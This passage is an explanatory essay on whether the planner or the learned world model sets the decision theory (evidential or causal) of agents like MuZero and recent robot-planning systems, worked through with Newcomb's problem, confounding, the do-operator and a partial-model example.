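# Where the decision theory lies in agents that plan with a learned world model

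## The question and the concepts it needs

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and goals. In most versions, the agent should take the action with the highest expected utility, but the versions differ on how to compute that expectation when an action is a sign of something it does not cause. Philosophers have argued over this since the late 1960s, mostly with people in mind. Artificial agents also raise an engineering question, because developers write some parts of an agent by hand and train others, and it is not obvious which part determines how the agent computes the expectation.

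Agents that plan with a learned world model have an unusually clear split between written and trained parts. The planner is a hand-coded procedure, often a tree search, that compares possible actions and picks one. The world model is a neural network that predicts what follows from an action, and developers train it on recorded experience. MuZero, the game-playing system from Google DeepMind, is the best-known example, and *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* describes its family as joining tree search with learned models. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) still use this design in *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, where world models are trained on a fixed dataset and then used in place of a simulator.

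Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, distinguishes the question of which decision theory people would want an AI to follow, which has a large literature, from the much less studied question of how decision theories and AI architectures map onto each other. Oesterheld leaves open which theory, if any, describes existing reinforcement learning algorithms.

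### One formula, two parts

An agent of this kind picks the action a that maximises

Σₒ P(o supposing a) × U(o)

where o runs over the possible outcomes, U(o) is how good an outcome is, and P(o supposing a) is how likely it is on the supposition that the agent does a. The planner supplies the maximising. The world model supplies P. The formula covers a single choice, but an outcome can be a whole future, so it also serves as a rough picture of an agent that plans many steps ahead.

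Decision theories differ over what "supposing" means in this formula. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* distinguishes two ways to suppose something, using an example from the Second World War. If we suppose that Germany did have nuclear weapons in 1944, we conclude that something must have stopped Hitler from using them, perhaps sabotage, because we know he never did. If we suppose instead that Germany had succeeded in building them, we conclude that he would probably have used them and the war might have gone the other way. The first way adds the supposition to what we already believe and revises our other beliefs to fit. The second imagines a world that matches the real one up to the relevant moment, departs from it just enough for the event to happen, and then follows the usual laws.

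The first kind of supposing turns the formula into evidential decision theory (EDT), which rates an action by the expected utility on learning that the agent took it, E[U | a]. The second turns it into causal decision theory (CDT), which rates an action by the expected utility if something set it from outside, E[U | do(a)], and nothing else in the formula has to change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* reports a theorem by James Joyce that derives either theory from constraints on an agent's preferences, depending on how one interprets the probabilities. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) notes that Leonard Savage's classical theory also leaves this choice open. Savage's formula takes a probability distribution over outcomes for each action as given, without specifying whether that distribution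 is evidential or causal.

The formula leaves open the agent's counterfactual semantics, which is the meaning of its predictions about what would happen "if I did this". In particular, the formula doesn't specify what varies with the action in those predictions and what stays fixed.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard case for telling the theories apart, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already forecast the choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone. In the version used here, the predictor is right 90% of the time and utility is just money.

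An EDT agent lets the chance of a full box move with the action, because the action is evidence about the forecast:

- one box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- two boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

So it takes one box. A CDT agent reasons that the boxes are already packed and that nothing it does now can alter them. It assigns some chance p to the box being full and keeps that p for both actions:

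- one box: p × $1,000,000
- two boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one, whatever p is, so the CDT agent takes both. The two calculations have the same payoffs, predictor and maximisation step, and differ only in how they treat p.

Philosophers still disagree about whether to take one box or both. One-boxers point out that agents who take one box nearly always leave richer. Two-boxers reply that a friend who could see inside the opaque box and wanted the agent to do well would advise taking both, whatever the box contained. In a 2009 survey of 931 respondents that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% favoured two boxes and 21.3% favoured one. Predicting what a given machine will do doesn't require settling this argument.

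Everitt and colleagues calculate that, with these payoffs, an EDT agent takes one box as soon as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, so the case doesn't depend on a near-perfect predictor. They add that people forecast each other at better than chance all the time, as employers do when they judge whether an applicant is trustworthy, and that a predictor of an AI system may be able to read its source code. A predictor, in this broad sense, is anything in the environment that responds to a forecast of the agent's action or policy. Oesterheld points out that successful software normally runs in many instances, and that a copy of an agent is a very good guide to what the agent will do.

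### Confounders and the do-operator

The expression do(a) comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates it with a treatment for high blood pressure, where education and health insurance normally influence who takes the drug. In a version with invented numbers, the drug has no effect and half the patients have insurance. Of the insured, 80% take the drug and 70% get their blood pressure under control. Of the uninsured, 20% take it and 40% get their blood pressure under control.

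In the records, 64% of the people who took the drug did well, against 46% of those who did not. The 64% is a correct forecast for a patient who happens to be taking the drug, but it is not a reason to take it, because insurance is a confounder, a factor that influences both the action and the outcome, so that they correlate without one causing the other. If a coin flip decides who gets the drug, insurance no longer affects who takes it, and 55% do well in both groups.

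The 64% is a conditional prediction, a prediction of what usually accompanied an action in the data. The 55% is an interventional prediction, of what would follow if something set the action independently of its usual causes. The do-operator marks the second kind. With s for the confounding factor, the two calculations are

P(o | a) = Σₛ P(o | s, a) × P(s | a)

P(o | do(a)) = Σₛ P(o | s, a) × P(s)

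and the only difference is the last term. Conditioning on the action updates the belief about s. Intervening cuts the link from s to the action, so the belief about s stays where it was.

Newcomb's problem has the same structure. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) draw it as a diagram in which every arrow stands for a causal influence. This requires adding a confounder, the agent's predisposition, which influences both its choice and the forecast. An agent that conditions on its action learns something about that predisposition, and so about what is in the box.

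Conditioning can also lead an agent to a worse choice. Everitt and colleagues describe a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. Stroking a kitten has a utility of 1 and having the parasite has a utility of −10. Half of all agents carry the parasite; 80% of carriers stroke the kitten, and 20% of the others do. An EDT agent computes an expected utility of −7 for stroking and −2 for refraining, so it refrains. A CDT agent computes −4 and −5, so it strokes the kitten. The EDT agent gives up the pleasure of stroking because stroking is evidence of the parasite, even though refraining doesn't change whether it has the parasite.

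A table of probabilities is enough to compute P(o | a), but computing P(o | do(a)) also requires a causal graph. Everitt and colleagues show that a modeller can treat the hidden factor as plain chance without changing the probability of any observable action or outcome. EDT agents then behave as before, but CDT agents may not. This matters for trained systems because two world models could predict observed histories equally well and still lead a CDT agent to different choices. According to MacDermott and colleagues, estimating the probabilities EDT uses requires only observations of similar agents facing the same decision, whereas estimating those CDT uses would involve assigning actions at random, in a way that no predictor could have foreseen.

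Defining CDT through interventions is disputed, and it is only one of several formulations. Schwarz's *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* raises three problems for it and suggests that fixing them leads more or less back to the older versions by David Lewis and Brian Skyrms. All of these versions recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

### Choosing a whole policy

In policy-level choice, an agent chooses a rule from observations to actions and rates the rule as a whole. In a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the predictor puts $1 million in the second box only if it expects the agent to take just that box on seeing it full. An agent that sees the million and chooses one action at a time will take both boxes under either EDT or CDT, because there is nothing left to infer. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, MacDermott and colleagues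 calculate that such an agent can expect to win $11,000, while an agent bound in advance to leave the $1,000 in the first box can expect $990,010. To get the larger sum without a binding promise, an agent has to choose a rule and rate it as if it had not yet looked. Policy-level choice can be combined with either theory, but the two can still recommend different actions. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, policy-level EDT cooperates and policy-level CDT (with causation understood physically) defects.

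### When the theories agree

The two formulas above give the same result whenever P(s | a) = P(s), meaning that the action gives no information about any hidden factor that affects the outcome. This holds if nothing predicts the agent and nothing that influences the agent's action is hidden from the model.

The second condition matters because if an influence is visible to the model, the model can take it into account directly, and the action then provides no further evidence about it. Defenders of EDT rely on this in the tickle defence. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* presents the defence using an imaginary gene that causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. A person who notices the desire already has the evidence about the gene, and smoking provides no more. EDT and CDT then agree that smoking is fine in this fictional case. For a trained agent, the condition must also cover the training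 data. If the people whose actions were recorded acted on something the records leave out, the model's predictions will be confounded by it, even if everything that influences the agent itself is visible to the model.

Most benchmark tasks meet both conditions. Everitt and colleagues say that a clean separation between agent and environment is accurate for a program that plays chess, go or video games. They also prove that their step-by-step versions of EDT and CDT coincide when the hidden state has only one possible value. Policy-level choice usually agrees with them, but not always. Oesterheld mentions the case of the absent-minded driver, who cannot remember which exit he has already passed, and for whom the best plan made in advance can differ from the best action on the spot.

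A high score on Atari games is therefore compatible with either theory. Two agents could use the same networks, one computing E[U | a] and the other E[U | do(a)], and make the same move every time. Horwich (1985), in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, argues something similar about people, that intuitions about familiar decisions cannot settle the dispute. To find out which theory an agent follows, one has to break one of the two conditions deliberately, by adding a predictor or hiding an influence on the action, and observe what the agent does.

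### Four candidate answers

One possible answer is that the planner sets the decision theory, because it chooses the action and determines which quantity is maximised. If the model can answer both conditional and interventional queries, a developer could have the search maximise E[U | a] or E[U | do(a)], or have it rate whole policies. If this answer is right, rewriting the search while keeping the networks should change what the agent does in Newcomb's problem, and reading the code should largely show which decision theory the agent follows.

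Another view is that the model sets the decision theory, because the search maximises whatever numbers it receives, and those numbers determine what "supposing" an action means. The same search code could then yield different decision theories with different world models. In his forum post *Misc questions about EfficientZero*, Daniel Kokotajlo asked whether EfficientZero, a more data-efficient descendant of MuZero, approximates EDT. He guessed that it does, because he saw nothing in the search that performs causal interventions and so expected the network's predictions to approximate conditioning. He also thought he was probably wrong, and recalled a paper by Oesterheld which, as he remembered it, argued that neural networks approximate CDT under some conditions.

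Kokotajlo's hesitation suggests a third possibility, that training sets the decision theory through both parts. Whether a network's predictions are conditional or interventional depends on how the actions in its training data were chosen. Data with randomly assigned actions resembles the coin-flip trial much more than data with habitual actions does. Training also shapes any learned component that steers the search. MacDermott and colleagues name both design and training as influences on a system's decision theory. Two agents with the same code and architecture could then choose differently in Newcomb's problem solely because of their training histories.

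The remaining candidate is that the division is mistaken. The formula assumes that an agent can first learn what would follow from its actions and then apply a rule for choosing among them. If learning what would follow already commits the agent to a view about what to hold fixed, there may be no separate decision theory in either part.

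## What the search code fixes in MuZero and similar agents

If the planner sets the decision theory, we should be able to find the line of its code that does so. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes all of MuZero's search, which is short enough to check line by line.

MuZero builds on AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program for Go, chess and shogi. AlphaZero's search used the rules of the game to work out the position after a move, list the legal moves and recognise the end of a game. MuZero isn't given the rules, so a neural network supplies the next position, and the search checks for legal moves only at the position actually on the board. The search can also continue past the end of a game, where the network should have learned to keep predicting the same value. Otherwise the search is much the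 same as AlphaZero's, with additions for single-player games and for rewards that arrive during a game.

### The three functions

MuZero's networks implement three functions. Superscripts count imagined steps into the future.

- The representation function, s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ), turns the observations so far into a hidden state, which is a block of numbers.
- The dynamics function, rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ), takes a hidden state and an action and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state.
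- The prediction function, pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ), takes a hidden state and returns a policy p, with a probability for each next action, and a value v, which estimates future reward.

Together, h and g are the world model, and f is a combined policy and value network, although Schrittwieser and colleagues call all three "the model". In Go, h receives the last eight board positions. In Atari games, it receives the last 32 frames and the 32 actions that led to them, because an action may have no visible effect.

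The hidden state only has to support accurate predictions of reward, value and policy, so it doesn't have to describe the board or the screen. The dynamics function is deterministic, so it returns a single next state for each state and action, even in a game that involves chance.

### One simulation of the search

The search builds a tree in which each node is a hidden state and each branch is an action. For every action a at a node s, it stores a visit count N(s, a), an average return Q(s, a), the policy network's probability P(s, a), and the predicted reward and next state. The search runs repeated simulations, each consisting of selection, expansion and backup.

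Selection starts at the root and picks an action at each node by a rule known as PUCT:

aᵏ = argmaxₐ [ Q(s, a) + P(s, a) × √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a)) × (c₁ + log((Σ_b N(s, b) + c₂ + 1) / c₂)) ]

The sums run over all actions b at the node, and the constants are c₁ = 1.25 and c₂ = 19,652. The first term favours actions that have done well so far. The second favours actions to which the policy network gives a high probability and which the search has rarely tried. With only a few visits the logarithm is close to zero, so the last factor is about 1.25. Because rewards differ in size from game to game, MuZero rescales Q to lie between 0 and 1, using the smallest and largest values in the tree so far.

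When selection reaches an action that the search has not tried from that node, expansion calls g once to get the reward and the next hidden state, and then f once to get that state's policy and value. Backup carries the result up the path. For the action at the root, the return from a simulation that went l steps deep is

G = r¹ + γr² + … + γˡ⁻¹rˡ + γˡvˡ

where γ is the discount factor. The search averages G into Q and adds one to N, and it does the same for every other action on the path, counting from that action onwards.

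MuZero runs 800 simulations in board games, or 50 in Atari, and then chooses an action by visit count. While it generates training data in Atari, it picks action a with probability N(a)^(1/T) / Σ_b N(b)^(1/T), where N(a) is the visit count of a. The temperature T falls from 1 to 0.25 over training, which shifts the choice towards the most-visited action. MuZero then carries out that one action, receives a new observation and searches again.

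### A tree with two actions

Suppose the root has two actions, A and B, and the policy network gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. There are no rewards along the way and no discounting, so each simulation returns only the value at the new leaf. The invented values already lie between 0 and 1, so they don't need rescaling.

| Simulation | PUCT score of A | PUCT score of B | Action taken at the root | Value at the new leaf | A: visits, average | B: visits, average |
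|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | A | 0.50 | 1, 0.50 | 0, – |
| 2 | 0.875 | 0.500 | A | 0.10 | 2, 0.30 | 0, – |
| 3 | 0.654 | 0.707 | B | 0.70 | 2, 0.30 | 1, 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.733 | 1.133 | B | 0.80 | 2, 0.30 | 2, 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.800 | 1.083 | B | 0.75 | 2, 0.30 | 3, 0.75 |

Before the first visit, the formula gives every action a score of zero, so the search needs a rule for ties. Here it takes the action with the higher probability, which is A. The second simulation goes through A again and looks one step further, where the network predicts a much lower value. This lowers A's average to 0.30, so the search tries B for the first time. After five simulations, B has three of the five visits. The agent then picks B 60% of the time at T = 1 and 84% of the time at T = 0.25.

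The two probabilities and the five leaf values come from the networks. The search computes everything else in the table from them.

### Which lines query the model

| Step | Network call | Input |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up the root | h | the observations so far |
| Setting up the root | f | the root's hidden state |
| Selection | none | stored counts, averages and probabilities |
| Expansion | g | a hidden state and a candidate action |
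| Expansion | f | the new hidden state |
| Backup | none | stored rewards and the new value |
| Final choice | none | visit counts |

A candidate action enters the networks only as the second argument of g. In Atari, the code turns the action into a one-hot vector, spreads that vector over a grid and stacks the grid on top of the hidden state. The code has only one kind of query, which looks the same whether the action is read as something the agent has learned about itself or as something set from outside.

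Kokotajlo noted that EfficientZero's search performs no causal interventions, and the same is true of MuZero's. But MuZero's search also has no step that treats the action as evidence and revises a belief about some hidden factor. The lack of interventions therefore doesn't establish that the predictions are conditional, because that also depends on what the network learned.

The search inserts candidate actions itself, whatever the agent would normally have done, but this has no effect on what g has learned to return for them. Choosing the input this way therefore does not by itself make g's output a prediction of what would happen if the action were set from outside. Similarly, an analyst could flip a coin to decide which row of the blood pressure records to look up, and the row for the drug would still give the confounded 64%, not the 55% from the coin-flip trial.

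The wording of research papers also doesn't settle whether these agents condition on an action or intervene on it. Schrittwieser and colleagues define the value as expected reward given past observations and future actions. Both appear to the right of the same conditioning bar, so the definition reads like E[U | a]. *DWM* (2026), which covers a related family of robot models, describes the predictor's output as the model's belief after "observing" the history and "taking" the action, which reads more like E[U | do(a)]. In both cases the code is a function of a state and an action.

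### The training loss

Training doesn't add the missing label. MuZero stores its past games, samples a stretch of one of them and passes the observations up to that point through h. It then applies g five times in a row, each time with the action that the agent really took at that step. Leaving out the index for the starting time, the loss is

l(θ) = Σₖ [ lʳ(uₖ, rᵏ) + lᵛ(zₖ, vᵏ) + lᵖ(πₖ, pᵏ) ] + c‖θ‖²

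Here k runs from 0 to K = 5, θ stands for the weights of all three functions, superscripts mark predictions and subscripts mark targets:

- uₖ is the reward that the agent actually received.
- zₖ is the value target. In board games it is the final result. In Atari it is the discounted sum of the next ten real rewards plus the search's own value estimate at the end of them.
- πₖ is the distribution of visits from the search at that step, so the policy network learns to imitate the search.

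The last term penalises large weights. So g learns from recorded actions, and the search then uses it to make predictions about candidate actions. If something outside g's inputs influenced the recorded actions, those predictions may be confounded, and nothing in the search code would correct them.

Schrittwieser and colleagues call the aim of this kind of training value equivalence. A path through the model should earn the same total reward as the corresponding path through the real environment, and the model's states need not match real ones. Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gives a more exact definition, based on a calculation called a Bellman update. The update takes any function v that assigns values to states and a policy π, and computes a new value for each state:

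(T_π v)(s) = E[ r + γ v(s′) ]

where r is the next reward and s′ the next state when π picks the action. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions, if they produce the same updates for all of them. Grimm counts MuZero among the methods that this principle explains. As *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) points out, conventional ways of learning a model ignore what the model is for and may spend capacity on irrelevant detail. A value-equivalent model can leave that detail out, and at equal capacity it can outperform a conventional one.

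This can make it harder to identify an agent's decision theory. A value-equivalent model of Newcomb's problem has to predict the payoff correctly, but it doesn't need a separate entry for whether the box is full. The hidden state may therefore contain no belief about the box, in which case nobody can check whether that belief changes with the action. It may be possible to add such an entry without much disruption. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a version of MuZero that also had to predict observations. Its model was slightly more accurate, and its behaviour was qualitatively the same. However, their tests covered games and simulated control tasks, where nothing predicts the agent.

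### What the code does fix

The search code does settle several things, and some of them matter for decision theory.

The search code fixes the agent's options. At the root, the search compares the legal actions, and deeper in the tree it can include any action in the set the developers defined. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can't make a binding promise to leave the $1,000 behind unless the developers made promising one of its actions.

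The search code also fixes how returns are combined. Q is a plain average, so the search gives no extra weight to bad outcomes. The average is over continuations in the tree, not over chance outcomes. Because g returns a single next state, any sum Σₒ P(o supposing a) × U(o) must be computed inside the network, and the search receives only the total. In Newcomb's problem, the search therefore has no variable for the chance p that the box is full, and no code that could update p or hold it constant. A planner that listed the hidden possibilities and weighted them itself would have to use either P(s | a) or P(s) as the weights, which would fix the semantics.

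The search code also does the maximising. It applies PUCT at every node on the path, so it rates the first action assuming that later choices will also favour high-value actions.

The number of simulations and the discount factor limit how far ahead the search looks. With the Atari discount of 0.997, a reward 333 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. Anything beyond the last imagined step affects the choice only through the value network's estimate, v, and this would include the response of a predictor that reacts later than the tree reaches. Hamrick and colleagues varied the tree depth and found that looking only two steps ahead during training worked surprisingly well, even in Go on a small board.

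Finally, the code fixes when the agent chooses, which is after it has made its current observation. The search starts from a root that already contains this observation and rates single actions from there. In the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, an agent that sees the million therefore never compares rules for what to do on seeing a full or an empty box. So MuZero's search as written doesn't make policy-level choices, and this is the one point in the dispute that can be settled by reading the code.

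### One planner and two models

Suppose that MuZero's search faces the standard version of Newcomb's problem, and that there are two trained models to plug into it. Both models describe a game that ends after one action and differ only in the numbers they return:

| | One box | Two boxes | The search chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | $900,000 | $101,000 | one box |
| Second model | $500,000 | $501,000 | two boxes |

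The first model gives the same numbers as EDT, and the second gives the same numbers as CDT with a 50% chance of a full box. Suppose the policy network gives both actions 0.5, the search tries each action once before comparing them, and the rescaling uses only values the search has found. The better action then has a rescaled value of 1 and the worse one 0, whichever model is in use. Over 50 simulations, the same PUCT code makes 46 visits to one box and 4 to two boxes with the first model, and 4 and 46 with the second, so changing the model reverses the choice.

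The numbers in this illustration are stipulated, so they don't indicate which of the two models a real training run would produce. The illustration does show that, for a planner with only one kind of query, the code alone doesn't determine whether the agent takes one box or two. That counts against the idea that the planner sets the decision theory in MuZero as written, but not against the same idea for a planner that can make two kinds of query to its model.

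How the code rescales Q values can still affect the agent's choice. The published search gives every untried action a Q of zero. If the rescaling counted those zeros as the minimum, the second model's $1,000 gap would be only about 0.2% of the scale. After 50 simulations, both actions would have 25 visits, and chance or the tie rule would decide between them. An observer who saw the agent take one box half the time could easily conclude that its decision theory was mixed or uncertain, when the search had run too few simulations to separate two close values.

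Researchers have swapped models while keeping the search fixed, though never to test decision theories. Hamrick and colleagues replaced the learned model in trained MuZero agents with the environment's simulator. Schrittwieser and colleagues compared MuZero's search in Go with AlphaZero's, which uses a perfect simulator. The learned model still worked well when the search ran about a hundred times longer than in training.

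### Systems of 2025 and 2026

Many recent systems with this division control robots. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) presents one of them, Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC. Its image encoder learned from more than a million hours of internet video with no record of actions. The developers then froze the encoder and trained a second network to predict how the encoder's features change when a robot arm moves. They trained this network on less than 62 hours of video of a Franka arm that people controlled remotely. The video included successful and failed attempts and had no task labels.

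The planner uses the cross-entropy method, which draws random action sequences from a bell curve, scores each one with the model, refits the curve to the best sequences and repeats. It has no search tree, policy network or value network. The score is the distance between the predicted features and the features of a goal image. In the main comparison, the planner drew 800 samples in each of ten rounds and looked one step ahead, which took 16 seconds per action. The robot carries out the first action and plans again. In two laboratories that don't appear in the training data, it picked up a cup and put it in place in 80% of trials, and a box in 65%.

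Assran and colleagues also ran the same kind of planner with Cosmos, a learned video generator. In the laboratory where they compared the two models, the robot grasped a cup in 60% of trials with their own model and in none with Cosmos. Cosmos was so slow that they gave it only a tenth of the samples, so the trials differed in sample count as well as in model.

*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez et al., 2026) provides a cleaner comparison. It scales up this design, with models of 22 million to 8 billion parameters and data from 12 robot platforms. The real-robot tests used the same planner settings for every model size. Success at lifting an object rose from 30% with the 4-billion-parameter model to 50% with the largest. With smaller models, the planner often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object, while with models of 2 billion parameters or more it kept the gripper closed.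 These differences come from the models' accuracy, not from predictors or confounders, but they show that behaviour can change a good deal while the planner stays the same.

Both systems predict a single future and train on absolute error, which is minimized by predicting the median. If taking one box coincided with a full box 90% of the time, the median prediction would be a full box. So these planners score one typical future for each action sequence rather than computing an expected utility of either kind. The question of what is held fixed in that future still arises.

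Other systems from 2026 vary the details and keep the division:

- *Visuo-Tactile World Models* (2026) runs the cross-entropy method on a model that takes in touch as well as vision.
- In *LaLa-World* (2026), the planner turns each candidate action into a sentence before passing it to the model.
- *DexLatentWorld* (2026), on robot hands, searches over sequences of five learned action codes, starting from the spread of codes in recorded data.
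- *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) keeps MuZero's search and replaces the single hidden state with a set of vectors for separate objects.
- *Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning* (2026) uses MuZero's search to choose among subgoals, each of which may take a different number of steps.

### Listing the queries

To carry out this check on another agent, find every call from the planner to a trained network, and write down what the call takes as input and where those inputs came from during training. The entries for the candidate action in some of the systems above would look like this:

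| System | What the model receives as the action | Source of the actions in training |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | a move or button press | the agent's own earlier games |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | seven numbers for the change in the arm's position, orientation and gripper | differences between recorded arm states |
| RoboJEPA | a change of state or a command, with an identifier for the robot | 23 public datasets, from remote control or automatic policies |
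| DexLatentWorld | a code of 32 numbers | a network that infers codes from recorded sequences |

The table shows that "action" can mean different things. In V-JEPA 2-AC, the recorded action is the movement the arm made, which may differ from the movement the operator wanted. If an obstacle stopped the arm, the data contain only the small movement, not the larger one the operator attempted. But the planner uses the same seven numbers as a command. An action code that a network infers from recorded sequences may even reflect events that the hand didn't cause, since it may pick up anything that distinguishes one recorded future from another.

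Other inputs may also change with the action. When RoboJEPA's actions are changes of state, hand-written code computes the arm's next state by adding the action to the current state, and passes the result to the model. So the code fixes one consequence of the action, that the arm ends up where the planner sent it, and the network predicts the rest.

Varying the action and plotting the score should reveal a mismatch between what an input meant in training and what the planner uses it for. Assran and colleagues did this for a simple reaching task. The movement that led to the goal image was −0.10 along one axis, and the model's best score was at about −0.05, so the direction was right but the distance was about half what it should have been. They also found that the model has to infer the direction of the axes from the camera image, often without the robot's base in view, and they tried several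 camera positions by hand before one worked well.

The most useful test for locating the decision theory is to log the inputs and outputs of every call to the model, then recompute the agent's choice from the log alone. If arithmetic on the logged numbers reproduces the choice, and no call marks the action as observed or set, then the model alone determines the semantics. If a call does carry such a marker, or a line of the search code reweights the model's outputs by a belief about some hidden factor, then the planner also helps determine the semantics.

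## What the learned model's predictions mean

Kokotajlo guessed in 2021 that EfficientZero approximates EDT, though he doubted it himself. He reasoned that the search performs no causal operation, so a network trained on recorded actions and their results should approximate conditional probabilities, and that an agent that maximises conditional expectations follows EDT.

According to one reply to *Misc questions about EfficientZero*, CDT is correct for a decider that can read the world and act on it, if the world has no access to the decision process, and EDT is correct for a passive process that only observes its own actions. Defenders of EDT would reject this, but it fits MuZero's construction in one respect. During training, the network is like an observer because it learns from actions that something else has already chosen. During play, the search uses the network's predictions to choose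 actions. Predictions that are accurate for an observer may lead to bad choices when used this way.

### The teddy bear and the grizzly

The example comes from *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020). An agent visits a forest and meets either a teddy bear or a grizzly bear, each with probability 0.5. It sees which bear it has met, then either hugs the bear or runs away. Hugging the teddy earns a reward of 1, hugging the grizzly −0.5, and running away 0.

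Suppose a developer trains a reward model whose inputs are the starting point and the two actions, but not the bear. The training data come from an agent that usually hugs teddies and runs from grizzlies. For an action a in the forest, the model learns

P(r | forest, a) = Σ_b P(b | forest, a) × P(r | b, a)

where r is the reward and b is the bear. By Bayes' rule,

P(b | forest, a) = P(b) × π(a | b) / Σ_c P(c) × π(a | c)

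where c also runs over the two bears, P(b) is the chance of meeting bear b, and π is the behaviour policy, the policy whose actions produced the training data. If the behaviour policy hugs 90% of teddies and 10% of grizzlies, then 90% of the hugs in the data are hugs of teddies. The model's average reward for "visit the forest, then hug" is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.85. If the behaviour policy never makes a mistake, the average is 1.

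The interventional prediction is

P(r | do(forest), do(a)) = Σ_b P(b) × P(r | b, a)

and for hugging it gives an average of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25. This is what an agent would earn by hugging whatever it met. The behaviour policy π appears in the conditional formula and not in the interventional one, so two agents that visit the same forest but treat bears differently will produce different conditional models.

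Rezende and colleagues then add an option to stay at home, which earns 0.6.

| Plan | How it is valued | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Visit the forest, then hug | conditional prediction, faultless behaviour policy | 1 |
| Visit the forest, then hug | interventional prediction | 0.25 |
| Visit the forest, hug a teddy, run from a grizzly | true average | 0.5 |
| Stay at home | true value | 0.6 |

The best choice is to stay at home, which is worth 0.6, because the planner can earn at most 0.5 on average in the forest. A planner that uses the conditional model goes to the forest because it expects to earn 1 there.

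The interventional prediction leads to the right choice here, but it underestimates the value of the forest because it rates a fixed sequence of actions, whereas the agent will see the bear before choosing its second action. If staying at home earned only 0.4, a planner comparing fixed sequences would still stay there, although the forest is worth 0.5. To get 0.5, a planner has to rate a rule for the second action, such as "hug if it is a teddy". Rezende and colleagues therefore apply the intervention to the policy, replacing π with a new rule ψ. This is more modest than the policy-level choice needed in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, because the rule covers only observations that the agent has yet to make and nothing in the forest responds to a prediction of the rule.

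### Why MuZero's model is partial

A partial model is a world model that neither receives nor predicts everything the agent observes. Rezende and colleagues name MuZero's model as a notable example. Its representation function receives the observations up to the present, but from then on the dynamics function receives only actions. When the search simulates "visit the forest, then hug", the network receives no input indicating which bear is there and doesn't generate a bear itself. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) repeats this classification of MuZero.

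The observations that the model leaves out become confounders, because the behaviour policy used them to choose the recorded actions and they also influence the rewards. Rezende and colleagues state the general rule that any information about the environment that the policy uses and the model lacks confounds the model. More data or a larger network doesn't help, because 1 is the correct average reward for the hugs in the data.

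In a deterministic environment, the starting point and the actions determine everything the agent will see, so a model loses nothing by leaving out later observations. Go and chess involve no chance, which is one reason MuZero's design works there. A model can also avoid the problem, even in a game of chance, by predicting each observation in full and feeding it back in before predicting the next one, but generating whole images at every step is slow.

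When MuZero trains on its own games, the conditional and interventional predictions for the first action in its search should agree, because the policy that chose the recorded action saw the same observations as the representation function. Rezende and colleagues confirm that the value network correctly estimates the return after one action. The bias begins with the second action, which the behaviour policy chose after seeing something new. In their tests with expectimax, a simple search that takes the best action at each decision and the average at each chance event, the unrepaired model misled the agent only at a depth of three or more. The search first reaches a second action at depth three, because the chance event counts as a level.

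MuZero's tree search handled the forest better than Rezende and colleagues expected, and they attributed this to several of its features. When the search first visits the forest, it receives the correct value for going there, which makes it less likely to return. The policy network can also help if grizzlies are more common than teddies, because it then gives running away a higher probability than hugging, and the search is less likely to explore the hug.

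This protection weakens as the search runs longer, because the search averages the values of all the nodes it visits. Suppose the first visit to the forest returns the correct 0.5 and every later visit continues to the hug and returns 1. The forest's average is then 0.75 after two visits and 0.95 after ten, both above the 0.6 for staying at home. An agent whose choices get worse when it searches longer may therefore have a confounded model, although ordinary prediction errors that build up with depth can produce the same pattern.

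### Recording a variable between the state and the action

Rezende and colleagues repair the model by recording one more quantity, z, at each step. z must lie between the agent's internal state and its action, so that the state influences the action only through z. Causal theory calls such a variable a backdoor. Finding one is often hard in medicine or economics, where nobody has a complete diagram of the influences, but an agent's developers can log any suitable quantity inside it because they built it.

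The simplest choice is the intended action, before the agent adds random exploration. In the forest, a competent agent intends to hug when it sees a teddy and to run when it sees a grizzly. Exploration then occasionally replaces the intended action with a random one. The repaired model learns how likely each intention is, and what follows from each pair of intention and action:

| Intention in the data | Probability | Average reward for hugging | Average reward for running |
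|---|---|---|---|
| Hug | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Run | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The value of a new rule ψ is then

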